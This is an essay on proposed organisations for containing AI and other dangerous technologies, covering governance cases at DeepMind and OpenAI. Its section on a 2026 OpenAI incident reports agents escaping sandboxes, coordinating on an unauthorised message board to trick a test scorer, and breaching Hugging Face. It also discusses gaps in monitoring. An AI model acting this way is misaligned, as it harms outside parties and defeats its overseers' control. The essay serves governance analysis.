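# New Organisations to Contain Dangerous Technologies: What Has Been Proposed and Whether It Can Be Built

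## What containment means and what kinds of organisation have been proposed

Containing a technology means keeping the power to limit, monitor or stop it while people develop and use it. The word "containment" was used earlier in Cold War diplomacy and nuclear engineering. Its current use in debates about artificial intelligence owes most to Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI unit. A containment organisation is a legally separate body (a company, a nonprofit, a statutory corporation or an association) whose main purpose is containment. Hardly any bodies are called containment organisations, but quite a few have done some of this work, including nuclear inspectorates and state liquor shops.

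*The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023) defines containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (Suleyman, 2025), which reprints part of the third chapter, extends that ability to every stage of development and deployment, and in some circumstances to preventing a technology from spreading at all. Suleyman does not settle on who should have this ability. He spreads the task across engineers, executives, lawmakers, diplomats and consumers, which is reasonable in a book for a general audience but gives little help to someone setting up an organisation.

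Containment is meant to address proliferation, the spread of a technology to more holders. Suleyman (2024) writes in *Containment for AI* that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s, Johannes Gutenberg's in Mainz, and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold just 69 cars eight years after he invented the first practical automobile in 1885; a little over a century later, there were more than two billion internal combustion engines. Each new holder makes control harder. A government can license and watch one press owner, but it needs an inspectorate for a thousand. Makers also lose control over how people use their inventions. According to Suleyman, Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music.

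Suleyman treats this spread as close to a law of history. The P2P Foundation's wiki page *Technological Containtment* summarises his book's list of past attempts to resist it: opposition to the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, and to foreign technology in general under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns and China's Qianlong emperor. None worked in the long run. But these were largely efforts to keep a technology out, so they are a poor test of whether anyone can govern one that is already in use. Mitcham and Fuchs, in their critical 2024 review *AI's Wave*, add that professional historians would find the book's picture of technology arriving in waves simplistic.

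### What containment includes, and what it leaves out

In the 2024 essay, Suleyman uses containment to cover regulation, technical safety, new governance and ownership models, and new kinds of accountability and transparency. He also wants treaties, compliance audits, licensing regimes, a different culture inside technology companies and a mass movement of citizens. He says regulation is necessary but not enough. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, he offers the European Union's AI Act as evidence. Some critics thought it too concerned with risks that do not exist yet, while others thought it short-sighted. Some accused big technology companies of watering it down, while others feared it would discourage research. Such disagreement is weak evidence that the law will fail, but it shows how many interests a regulator has to satisfy at once. A body with a narrower job might have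 fewer to satisfy.

Suleyman takes his Cold War model from George F. Kennan, the American diplomat who argued for keeping the Soviet Union behind its borders. He summarises Kennan's means as hard power together with economic and cultural pressure, and he borrows the programme's breadth and its length of a generation or more, but not its geopolitics. In a 2023 interview, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he said that he did not see technology as a Soviet-style adversary, and in the essay he describes the balance he wants as one between humans and their tools. Without the geopolitics, Kennan's rough test of whether Soviet power had advanced no longer applies, and containment of a technology has no test that simple.

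Containment includes the power to ban a technology, but it is not itself a ban. Suleyman's definition includes closing a technology down, and the essay speaks of remaining able "at the limit" to say no, so an organisation that could never stop anything would fall short of the definition. Suleyman and Bhaskar nevertheless think moratoriums are unlikely, because they cannot see what would persuade states or corporations to give up such valuable powers unilaterally. They also think bans are dangerous in themselves, because technologically stagnant societies tend towards collapse. This second claim is much more contestable than the first.

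Containment also differs from isolation, which means cutting a single AI system off from networks so that it cannot act on the outside world. Suleyman reserves the "sealed box" for a few cases, such as rogue AI malware or an engineered pathogen, but he has not kept the two meanings apart. In a later article he wrote of wanting a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that is "contained, value-aligned" and focused on human well-being. There the word describes a property of the machine. Readers of a charter that promises containment should find out which sense its drafters meant, because isolating a system in one laboratory does not control the same technology in others.

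His examples also conflict. He told Axios that today's extremely safe aircraft show successful containment through strict licensing, but his own essay lists planes among the inventions that spread widely. He thinks nuclear weapons have never been truly contained, because of the accidents, the close calls and the thousands of warheads still deployed, even though only a handful of states hold them and nobody has used them in war since 1945. Nuclear weapons are fairly well contained if the measure is the number of holders, while aviation fails on that measure but does very well on harm done under normal operation. An organisation needs to know whether it is trying to limit the number of holders or the harm, because licensing a thousand careful operators reduces harm but increases the number of holders.

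### New kinds of company in *The Coming Wave*

The book's fourteenth chapter lists ten steps toward containment: technical safety, audits, choke points to gain time, critics who become makers, businesses, governments, treaties, a culture of admitting failures, popular movements, and coherence among the other nine. New kinds of company fall under the fifth step, businesses. P2P Foundation describes this step as corporate governance "that unite[s] profit and purpose", meant to align "the incentives of the organizations behind technology with its containment". Suleyman would like companies to be designed from the outset to contain what they build, perhaps with hybrid structures that combine commercial and social aims.

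Summaries have made this step more demanding than it is in the book. A box beside *AI and society* (Heuer, 2024), a magazine interview with Suleyman, describes it as AI companies being guided by goals other than profit. The difference matters to founders because a company that gives up profit must find donors or a government to pay for its computers, whereas one that combines profit with purpose must find customers who will pay for restraint.

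In the interview, Suleyman called for companies with "a culture of containment ingrained in every facet", but admitted that he had found this incredibly difficult to push within established companies. The remark deserves some weight because he had spent years at DeepMind under Google's ownership and was by then two months into his job at Microsoft. The new companies of that period are not much more encouraging. Suleyman told Axios in September 2023 that he and his peers had "all set up public benefit corporations" as experiments in governance. Axios noted that his own company, Inflection AI, was one and that OpenAI was a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary. Six months later, he left Inflection for Microsoft.

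Mitcham and Fuchs find something "deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of the ten steps. Their main example is the proposed Apollo programme for AI safety. They argue that putting a man on the moon was a daunting engineering problem, while international AI safety is a "wicked" problem, closer to ending poverty. They are less critical of the steps on government and treaties, where European and American legislators had already begun to act. A review from NDU Press (2025), by contrast, objects that Suleyman relies too heavily on the nation-state as the only means of containment. Neither objection rules out a purpose-built organisation, but any such body would have to answer Mitcham and Fuchs's question of who could detect an uncontained development abroad and prevent it.

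The chapter also proposes a different type of organisation, an international AI Audit Authority that would monitor developments across borders. Suleyman discusses it under alliances, apart from the passage on companies, and does not group the two together. Nobody else seems to have written a founding text for organisations created for containment either, and the idea has no single origin. Its parts come from nuclear policy, alcohol control, financial supervision and AI governance, and the people who devised them were mostly solving local problems.

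### Five jobs

Sorted by what they would actually do all day, the proposals and their nearest real relatives come to five jobs.

- Develop the technology under a binding charter, so that the people building it cannot easily drop their restraints when money or rivalry presses; an example is the "global interest company", the form Suleyman wanted for DeepMind.
- Own the dangerous stage of the work, so that nobody else may lawfully carry it out; an example is the Atomic Development Authority, which a US State Department report proposed in 1946.
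- Sell a harmful product without seeking growth, so that people who want it have a legal supply and nobody has a reason to push it on them; an example is Systembolaget, the Swedish state's chain of alcohol shops.
- Inspect others, so that firms with a shared interest in avoiding disaster hold one another to a standard; an example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the standards authority that some proposed in 2026 for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) would do similar work.
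- Supply testing and isolation for a fee, so that a developer can buy skills and secure facilities that it lacks; an example is Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers.

A charter-bound developer or a restrained seller limits only its own conduct. It is easy to found because it needs no authority over anyone else, but its competitors remain free to do whatever it has pledged not to do. An inspectorate can restrain a whole industry, but only if firms agree to submit or a law compels them, and the firm that most needs inspection is usually the least willing to join.

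The other two jobs fit less neatly. An owner of the dangerous stage has to behave well itself and also keep everyone else out, so it needs the discipline of a good operator and the legal force of a state. A testing firm has no power over its clients beyond the contract. If it reports that a model is dangerous, the client can still release the model.

### Legal forms in plain words

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business and elect the directors. The directors may turn down a profitable product for the sake of public safety, but the shareholders can then replace them. Most of the proposed alternatives are meant to weaken the shareholders' power to do this.

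A public benefit corporation is a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The law lets them put safety first in a given decision but does not require them to. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so the public that is meant to benefit cannot.

A company limited by guarantee is a British type of company that has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, towards the debts if the company fails. Because there are no shares, nobody can buy control. After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, Warwick Business School suggested that a charitable company of this kind could address key governance challenges for AI firms. It may well address the problem of control, but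 it makes raising money harder because investors cannot buy a stake, and people seeking power would compete over who admits new members instead.

A purpose trust holds assets, such as a company's shares, for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries. The trustees vote the shares, and no heirs or investors can press them for a payout. But because no beneficiary can complain, someone else needs the right to take careless trustees to court. Some jurisdictions do not recognise such trusts.

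Legislatures create statutory corporations by passing an act that sets out the corporation's powers and duties. A statutory corporation can hold a legal monopoly, and private investors cannot buy it out or rewrite its purpose, though a later legislature can.

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for its members. It often works under a government agency. In American finance, for instance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority disciplines brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An agency in that position is a backstop regulator, which can act when the private body's discipline fails. Without one, a member that dislikes a ruling may resign.

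All these forms can gradually fail through capture or mission drift. Capture happens when an overseer comes to favour the interests of those it oversees, which can occur without bribery. Inspectors depend on the firms they inspect for fees, technical information and quite often their next job, and after some years they may come to see problems as the firms do. Mission drift happens when another goal, usually growth or survival, gradually replaces an organisation's founding purpose. For example, a developer founded for safety raises money to stay at the frontier, then needs revenue to repay the investors, then needs a faster product to earn it, and each step looks reasonable to the people taking it. Capture is mainly a danger for bodies that restrain others, and drift for those that restrain themselves, but a testing firm that depends on fees from the developers it tests is exposed to both.

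### What a founder has to decide

The choice of legal form should come late, after four more basic questions.

Containment could apply to a whole technology, one stage of its production, a product on sale or a single AI system. The narrower the target, the easier it is to specify what would count as failure.

Containment can be meant to guard against different threats. In his essay, Suleyman worries about hostile governments, fringe political parties and lone actors. A founder may be more afraid of the organisation's own investors, a competitor or the AI system itself. The difference matters because a charter can bind investors but has no effect on a hostile government.

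An organisation may draw its power from its own charter, contracts, its members' consent or statute. A useful test of that power is what the organisation could lawfully do if somebody refused an instruction.

A containment organisation could be funded by customers, member firms, taxpayers or donors. Each brings a different pressure, and each can stop paying. An organisation that promises to watch over a technology for decades has to know where its money will come from after its founders have gone and the initial alarm has faded.

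## Deciding whether a new organisation is needed

A founder who has settled those four questions still has to show that the job needs a new body at all. A government could pass a law instead, or hire more people at an agency it already has. The case for a dedicated organisation rests on five claims:

1. Some technologies are too dangerous to spread unchecked.
2. Competing firms cannot restrain themselves alone.
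3. Existing regulators lack the knowledge, the speed or the access to restrain them.
4. A dedicated body could have all three.
5. Somebody would give that body enough authority to matter.

An inspectorate with power over a whole industry needs all these conditions to hold, but more modest organisations need fewer. A testing company doesn't need authority if it has clients. A developer under a binding charter doesn't depend on regulators being slow, but it depends on an unusual kind of firm managing what ordinary firms cannot.

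### Can anyone hold a technology back?

Suleyman comes close to ruling out containment. He holds that foundational technologies, which other inventions build on, always spread. If there really were no exceptions, a containment organisation could only delay the spread. Delay can be valuable, but it is harder to raise money for than prevention.

There are quite a few exceptions. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas lists technologies that states and companies delayed, dropped or never built. By his count, governments undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima one, was never built. England went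 without mechanised sawmills for centuries because investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas suspects that the true number is higher, because weapons that nobody built get little attention and later writers tend to assume that they would never have worked. That is a fair point, but his list mixes very different cases. The Soviet Union's early version of the internet never got past a committee, and states gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of the risk and expense. Such cases show that technologies are less inevitable than they look afterwards, but not that anyone can contain one on purpose. Maas himself says that restraint came from real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the most useful cases for someone founding a new organisation, whatever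 each country's motives, because the weapon plainly worked and other states already had it.

Maas and Suleyman both list the Tokugawa shoguns' 250-year ban on firearms. Maas counts it as restraint, while Suleyman puts the shoguns among those who resisted technology and failed. They disagree about how long containment has to last, and 250 years would be long enough for most founders of a new organisation.

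AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set itself a stricter standard. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm that would fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, studied three, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares:

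- Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion a year. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even the research.
- Nuclear power spread widely from the 1950s, but Italy banned it and American safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route.

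Disapproval was strong in all three cases, and for medicine and nuclear power it came with enforceable rules. AI Impacts guesses that if a drug company had defied the US Food and Drug Administration and infected volunteers, it might not have survived losing the respect of doctors. Scientists had the most influence while a field was young and small. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years. Limits on use also slowed the technology's development. Builders completed fewer nuclear plants from about 1970, so they learned less about how to build them cheaply.

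The easiest feature for a founder to copy is the set of incentives that nuclear regulators face. An official who approves a reactor that later fails takes the blame, while one who approves a good reactor gets little credit and one who rejects a good reactor goes unpunished. These incentives lead to very cautious decisions, even with billions of dollars at stake, and also to bad ones. An organisation set up to refuse approval can therefore do harm even when it works as designed. AI Impacts thinks that public support for the present nuclear safety regime is gravely mistaken, and that limits on nuclear power have at times caused thousands of deaths a year.

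AI Impacts also doubts that anyone was very tempted to supply vaccines earlier. Most of the gain would have gone to the public, and it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. A company that sells AI can keep much more of the gain from its product.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a clearer success. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants whose damage to the ozone layer Suleyman cites as an unintended harm. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, uses it as a precedent for a treaty on AI, along with nuclear arms control and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such a treaty, but he acknowledges the differences. He puts the CFC market at about $10 billion and the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, at $4 trillion.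 The size of a market and the value of a company are not comparable, but the AI industry certainly has more to lose than the makers of refrigerants had. The chemical companies were also developing substitutes.

AI also lacks most of the other conditions. Among those that helped in the past, Maas names a long, uncertain development period with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution that owned the work, and public aversion. He finds these weak or absent in AI, where developers can sell a product at almost every stage. Scher adds that private firms do most of the work and that more useful models are also more dangerous. AI Impacts says that anyone can identify a half-built reactor, but a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. The scale of failure may also differ. Two nuclear plants produce roughly twice the waste of one, but a single AI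 system might endanger everyone, and then even a regime as strict as the nuclear one would be too weak.

The hardware is the main reason for hope. Scher estimates that roughly three factories in the world make the central component of advanced AI chips. The widely used H100 chip draws about as much power as a home, so a site with 50,000 uses as much as a town and is hard to hide. He is much less sure about detecting smaller sites, and he calls a ban on research one of the weak points of his plan. The hardware bottleneck may also not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chips are multiplying quickly in smaller countries, that companies keep publishing ways to train a model across scattered machines, and that developers are racing to automate AI research. Nobody knows how far these trends can go before restraint becomes impossible, and governments may not find out until they have passed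 that point.

Restraint is common enough to be worth organising, and it is most likely to work where somebody starts early and controls a scarce input. There is much less historical evidence that a body can succeed through disapproval alone.

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides the best evidence so far on whether a competing developer can restrain itself. The company was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and meant to isolate them from the internet, but they got out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

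*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, this gained them nothing, because most already had the answer and the scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade.

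The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and several credentials from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

The weeks before the attack are more instructive than the attack for anyone designing an organisation. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it, wiped the message board as a side effect, and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know the board existed or what it meant. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it. It had gone to the police without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI's own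 alarm went off on 19 July, and two days later the company told the public that its models were responsible.

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented this. It was monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, it also found that the instructions and software around its public product could make a model over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI produced both figures after improving its monitors with hindsight, and METR and Redwood did not check them. Even if the figures are greatly overstated, they suggest that OpenAI had better safeguards on its customers' use of a model than on its own internal use.

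OpenAI also had not made it clear enough who should act. It has since written firmer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The evidence linking carelessness to competition comes from a *New York Times* report of 29 September, which *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces in part. Months before the incident, two employees emailed senior executives to say that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The account relies on messages that the newspaper saw and on workers whom it did not name, and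 Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of the industry. If the account is accurate, the executives put a release date ahead of a specific warning about the weakness that mattered in the incident.

Booth reports a similar incident at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which learned of unauthorised access by an internal deployment of its Mythos model when the model emailed a researcher. Models have also reached outside systems during tests that contractors ran. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that similar escapes had been happening inside the company for some time.

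But OpenAI's response to the breach suggests that "cannot" is too strong. It paused a type of training on models that it intended to release, moved staff to security, and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. It did this without a court order and despite fierce competition, and it describes the cost and delay as significant. However, it acted after its models had broken into another company, and the employees who reportedly asked for more care beforehand did not get it. An outside body would be most useful in that earlier period, before a breach.

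### What an outside body could add

The regulators were weak partly because they lacked laws to enforce. Booth notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the breach. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version his colleagues passed, before lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it, would have covered the breach. As of July 2026, no law governed the security of models that developers ran only internally.

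Limited access was a separate problem. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. This was remarkable openness for a company in trouble, but OpenAI chose the dates they could study. The agreed scope also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of its own investigation and remedies. Anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI again would need to know about all three. METR has since asked for independent inquiries into root causes, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

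Governments can also prevent a testing body from getting access to models. The US government for a time blocked American developers from giving early access to Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models. CNA reported the end of that block in October 2026.

Speed matters less than it may seem. The attack on Hugging Face took a few days, and no outside agency could have stopped it in that time by sending letters. To prevent it, an inspector would have had to insist, some months earlier, that the monitors cover every test of a capable model. Existing agencies can act on that timescale if they know what to insist on.

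A dedicated body could plausibly have the knowledge, since three people learned a good deal in six days. But a government agency could hire the same people, and METR's inquiry shows that expertise does not by itself bring access. The stronger argument for a separate body is that the people deciding whether a test was safe would not have bonuses that depend on a launch date. AI Impacts suggests looking at something like the ethics boards that approve medical experiments, whose members gain little when a trial goes ahead.

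Authority is the least certain of the five claims. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have drawn from the atomic age, finds that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious plans politically possible, although most of them fail. The standard cautionary example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The review cites Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. The breach did create an opening of sorts, though one far short of an organisation with power to order a shutdown. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that, in the week OpenAI admitted responsibility, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow,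 suspend or shut them down.

### Better engineering, or the law that already exists

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, did not join the roughly 400 scientists who called in October 2026 for an international body on containment standards. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI.

Much of OpenAI's own account fits this, including that its monitors were off and its warnings went to the wrong people. Heidy Khlaaf, who once audited systems used in nuclear power plants, told Booth that OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed, and that nuclear operators often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher whom Straight Arrow interviewed, objects to the phrase "going rogue" as a way of blaming the model for a company's failed experiment.

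OpenAI itself does not think engineering covers the whole problem. It traces part of the behaviour to training, when agents increasingly probed systems beyond their tasks and were sometimes rewarded for it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, told Booth that even the best isolation may not contain future models. If it does not, repairs will keep falling behind the models.

Even if LeCun is right, his diagnosis would weaken the case for a body that owns all frontier development, because ordinary repairs would be enough, but it would not do much to weaken the case for an inspectorate. Societies inspect boilers, aircraft and reactors because engineers make mistakes and managers have deadlines. OpenAI knew how to monitor a test and did not do it, so better engineering would not have helped unless somebody had made sure the company used it.

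Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considers loss of human control one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). She also told Reuters, according to CNA, that the AI Act is sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. The Act requires providers to assess risks continuously and maintain safety mechanisms, and the Commission has begun to use it. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission sent questions about safety to around ten firms with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some from China.

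The reply is serious because the Commission has the legal power that METR lacked. But Virkkunen also told reporters that competition is now so intense that firms may release products without testing them enough, and that some developers had been unable to control their own services. She added that models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes scarce talent and a lot of time. She therefore concedes most of what advocates of a new body say about firms and about knowledge, but disagrees about the remedy.

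The breach also shows a gap in her answer. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It is a difficult legal question how far a law about products on the European market applies to such a model. If the Act does not cover it, the obvious fix is to amend the Act. If it does, the Commission needs enough specialists to enforce it. Neither problem by itself requires a new institution.

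### Adding an institution or extending an old one

Scholars debated whether to create new institutions or reform old ones before the question arose for AI. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) draws on Karen Alter and Kal Raustiala, who hold that adding an institution is sometimes easier than changing or dismantling one that cannot cope. Stix expects that building a specialised body from scratch may be quicker and cheaper than restructuring an old one, which can take years and use up political goodwill. Her argument is about bodies set up by governments, so it applies only partly to private founders.

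She also warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that the first ones shape how governments deal with a technology for a long time. Experts disagree about where AI is heading, so a body designed for today's dangers may not suit later ones. Deciding not to create a body has lasting effects too. When something unexpected happens, governments usually use the institutions and legal texts they already have, because that is faster than creating new ones. This is a reason to have a suitable body in place before a crisis, but also to give new duties to an agency that people already know how to contact.

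Stix also warns founders to be precise about what the body will do. A coordinator, for example, brings its members together and helps them avoid duplicating work, but it can only amplify what they already agree on. It would be poorly suited to containment, which eventually requires overruling a member.

Lawmakers often extend existing agencies and create new ones at the same time. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act extended the work of existing market surveillance authorities and relied on new bodies to test and certify systems. Extension seems the better default where an agency already has legal power and lacks only people, since money can fix that in a year or two. A separate body makes more sense where the existing one has a conflicting duty. Virkkunen, for example, speaks for the enforcement of the AI Act, but she also told reporters that the most important task is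 to speed up the development of Europe's own AI models. An official who sincerely holds both aims may still find it awkward to stop a European developer.

### A test for what is missing

A founder can start from one specific action that would have prevented or limited a harm, and ask why nobody took it.

- **Law:** nobody had a duty to act, or the legal power to make others act.
- **Budget:** an existing body had the power but too few specialists or computers.
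- **Political decision:** a body had the power and the means, and the people in charge chose not to use them. They could overrule a new organisation just as easily.
- **Organisation:** nobody has the task, and every existing body that might take it on has a conflicting duty or cannot do it credibly.

The events of 2026 mostly fall under the first three. OpenAI could have kept the breach to itself because state laws set the reporting threshold so high, but legislators can lower it. The Commission is short of people who can evaluate advanced models, largely because of its budget. Britain's institute lost and then regained early access through political decisions in Washington.

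The inquiry into root causes comes closest to needing a new organisation. OpenAI cannot credibly investigate itself, and METR has the skill but works within the scope the developer accepts. A standing investigator could do the job if it had a legal right to enter the premises, see the training records and choose its own questions. Without that right, it would face the same limits METR accepted in August.

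## Keeping an AI developer bound to its purpose

A developer that restrains only itself is easy to found, but its restraint is harder to maintain once it costs money. Founders who foresee this try to write a charter lock, a rule that stops a company's owners or managers from dropping its purpose when it becomes expensive. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all tried this, and the founders of the last two were partly reacting against an earlier developer they didn't trust.

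### Project Mario

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The founders, who included Demis Hassabis and Suleyman, sold on the conditions that Google would keep the technology out of military use and that a board with outside members would oversee safety. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis, describes what happened to the safety board and to the plan that followed it.

The board, which was meant to keep DeepMind safe, met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans there, and four months later both were backing a new rival, OpenAI. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage of the book in which Hassabis is angry that his guests "used what they had heard to double-cross him". The board started poorly because its members learned the company's plans while remaining free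 to compete with it.

DeepMind's founders then sought control instead of advice. Under a plan called Project Mario, DeepMind would become a "global interest company", legally a company limited by guarantee. Three of its directors would come from DeepMind, three from Alphabet, Google's parent company, and three from outside both. Neither side could reach a majority of five without winning over two of the independents. This would greatly increase DeepMind's power at the expense of Alphabet, which could already decide any question by itself.

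DeepMind's founders sought $5 billion from backers who would receive no ownership stake. Hoffman offered $1 billion of it. Google refused to let the company become independent, and the talks ended in 2021 after several years.

The plan failed mainly because it needed Google's agreement and gave Google little reason to agree. Google owned DeepMind outright, including its research, software and employment contracts. The founders could resign, and many colleagues might have followed, but they would have had to start again without their code or Google's computers. No court, regulator or outside trustee had the authority to require a separation.

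Delay made it harder to separate DeepMind from Google. In 2014 DeepMind was a research laboratory with few products, and an owner could have given up some control over it without losing much. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google needed its best researchers for its own products. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. By then a separation would have meant giving away part of Google's core business. The founders had the most bargaining power just before they signed the sale, when they could still refuse.

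The military condition has not lasted either. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, has described trying and failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. The people best placed to object to a broken condition of the sale had become Google's employees. Hassabis stayed, and in 2026 he called for a standards body within the US government, which suggests he now expects restraint to come from outside the company, whatever he once hoped its charter would achieve.

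### The OpenAI board that had the power

OpenAI started with no shareholders, which was roughly the position Project Mario had hoped to reach. Fortune (2015) reported that OpenAI's founders planned to spend up to $1 billion on research that had non-commercial uses and that anyone could share, but donors gave only about $130 million.

In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. Investors could earn a limited multiple of their money, up to 100 times for the earliest, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high would seldom have limited anyone's returns. The stronger protection was the nonprofit board's control of the company. The board owed its duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors.

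OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers, had no seat or vote on the board. It offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him soon left the board.

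Nobody legally overruled the directors, who had every formal power that DeepMind's founders had wanted for a board. But the charter did not bind the staff, who could leave, or Microsoft, which could hire them. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Binding a board to a company's purpose achieves much less if the people who make the company valuable can leave within days.

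This episode is a weaker test of a safety lock than it looks. The directors gave the staff hardly any reasons for the dismissal, and a law firm that later investigated for the new board concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it. A board that could point to a specific dangerous model might keep more of its employees, especially if it had lined up a replacement chief executive and a second supplier of computers.

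The next change took longer and went somewhat better for the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had the authority to object, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation and removed its caps on profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, compared with Microsoft's 27%, and kept the right to choose the company's directors.

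Critics outside the company had objected to removing either the control or the caps, but only the control survived. The most likely explanation is that public officials cared about the control and could have gone to court over it. A founder who wants a safeguard to last should therefore give someone outside the organisation the legal right to defend it, preferably someone who doesn't want a job there.

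The foundation's oversight of the company still has weaknesses. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. The exception, Zico Kolter, chairs the foundation's safety committee, which can stop the release of a model. But that power would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal tests.

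### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

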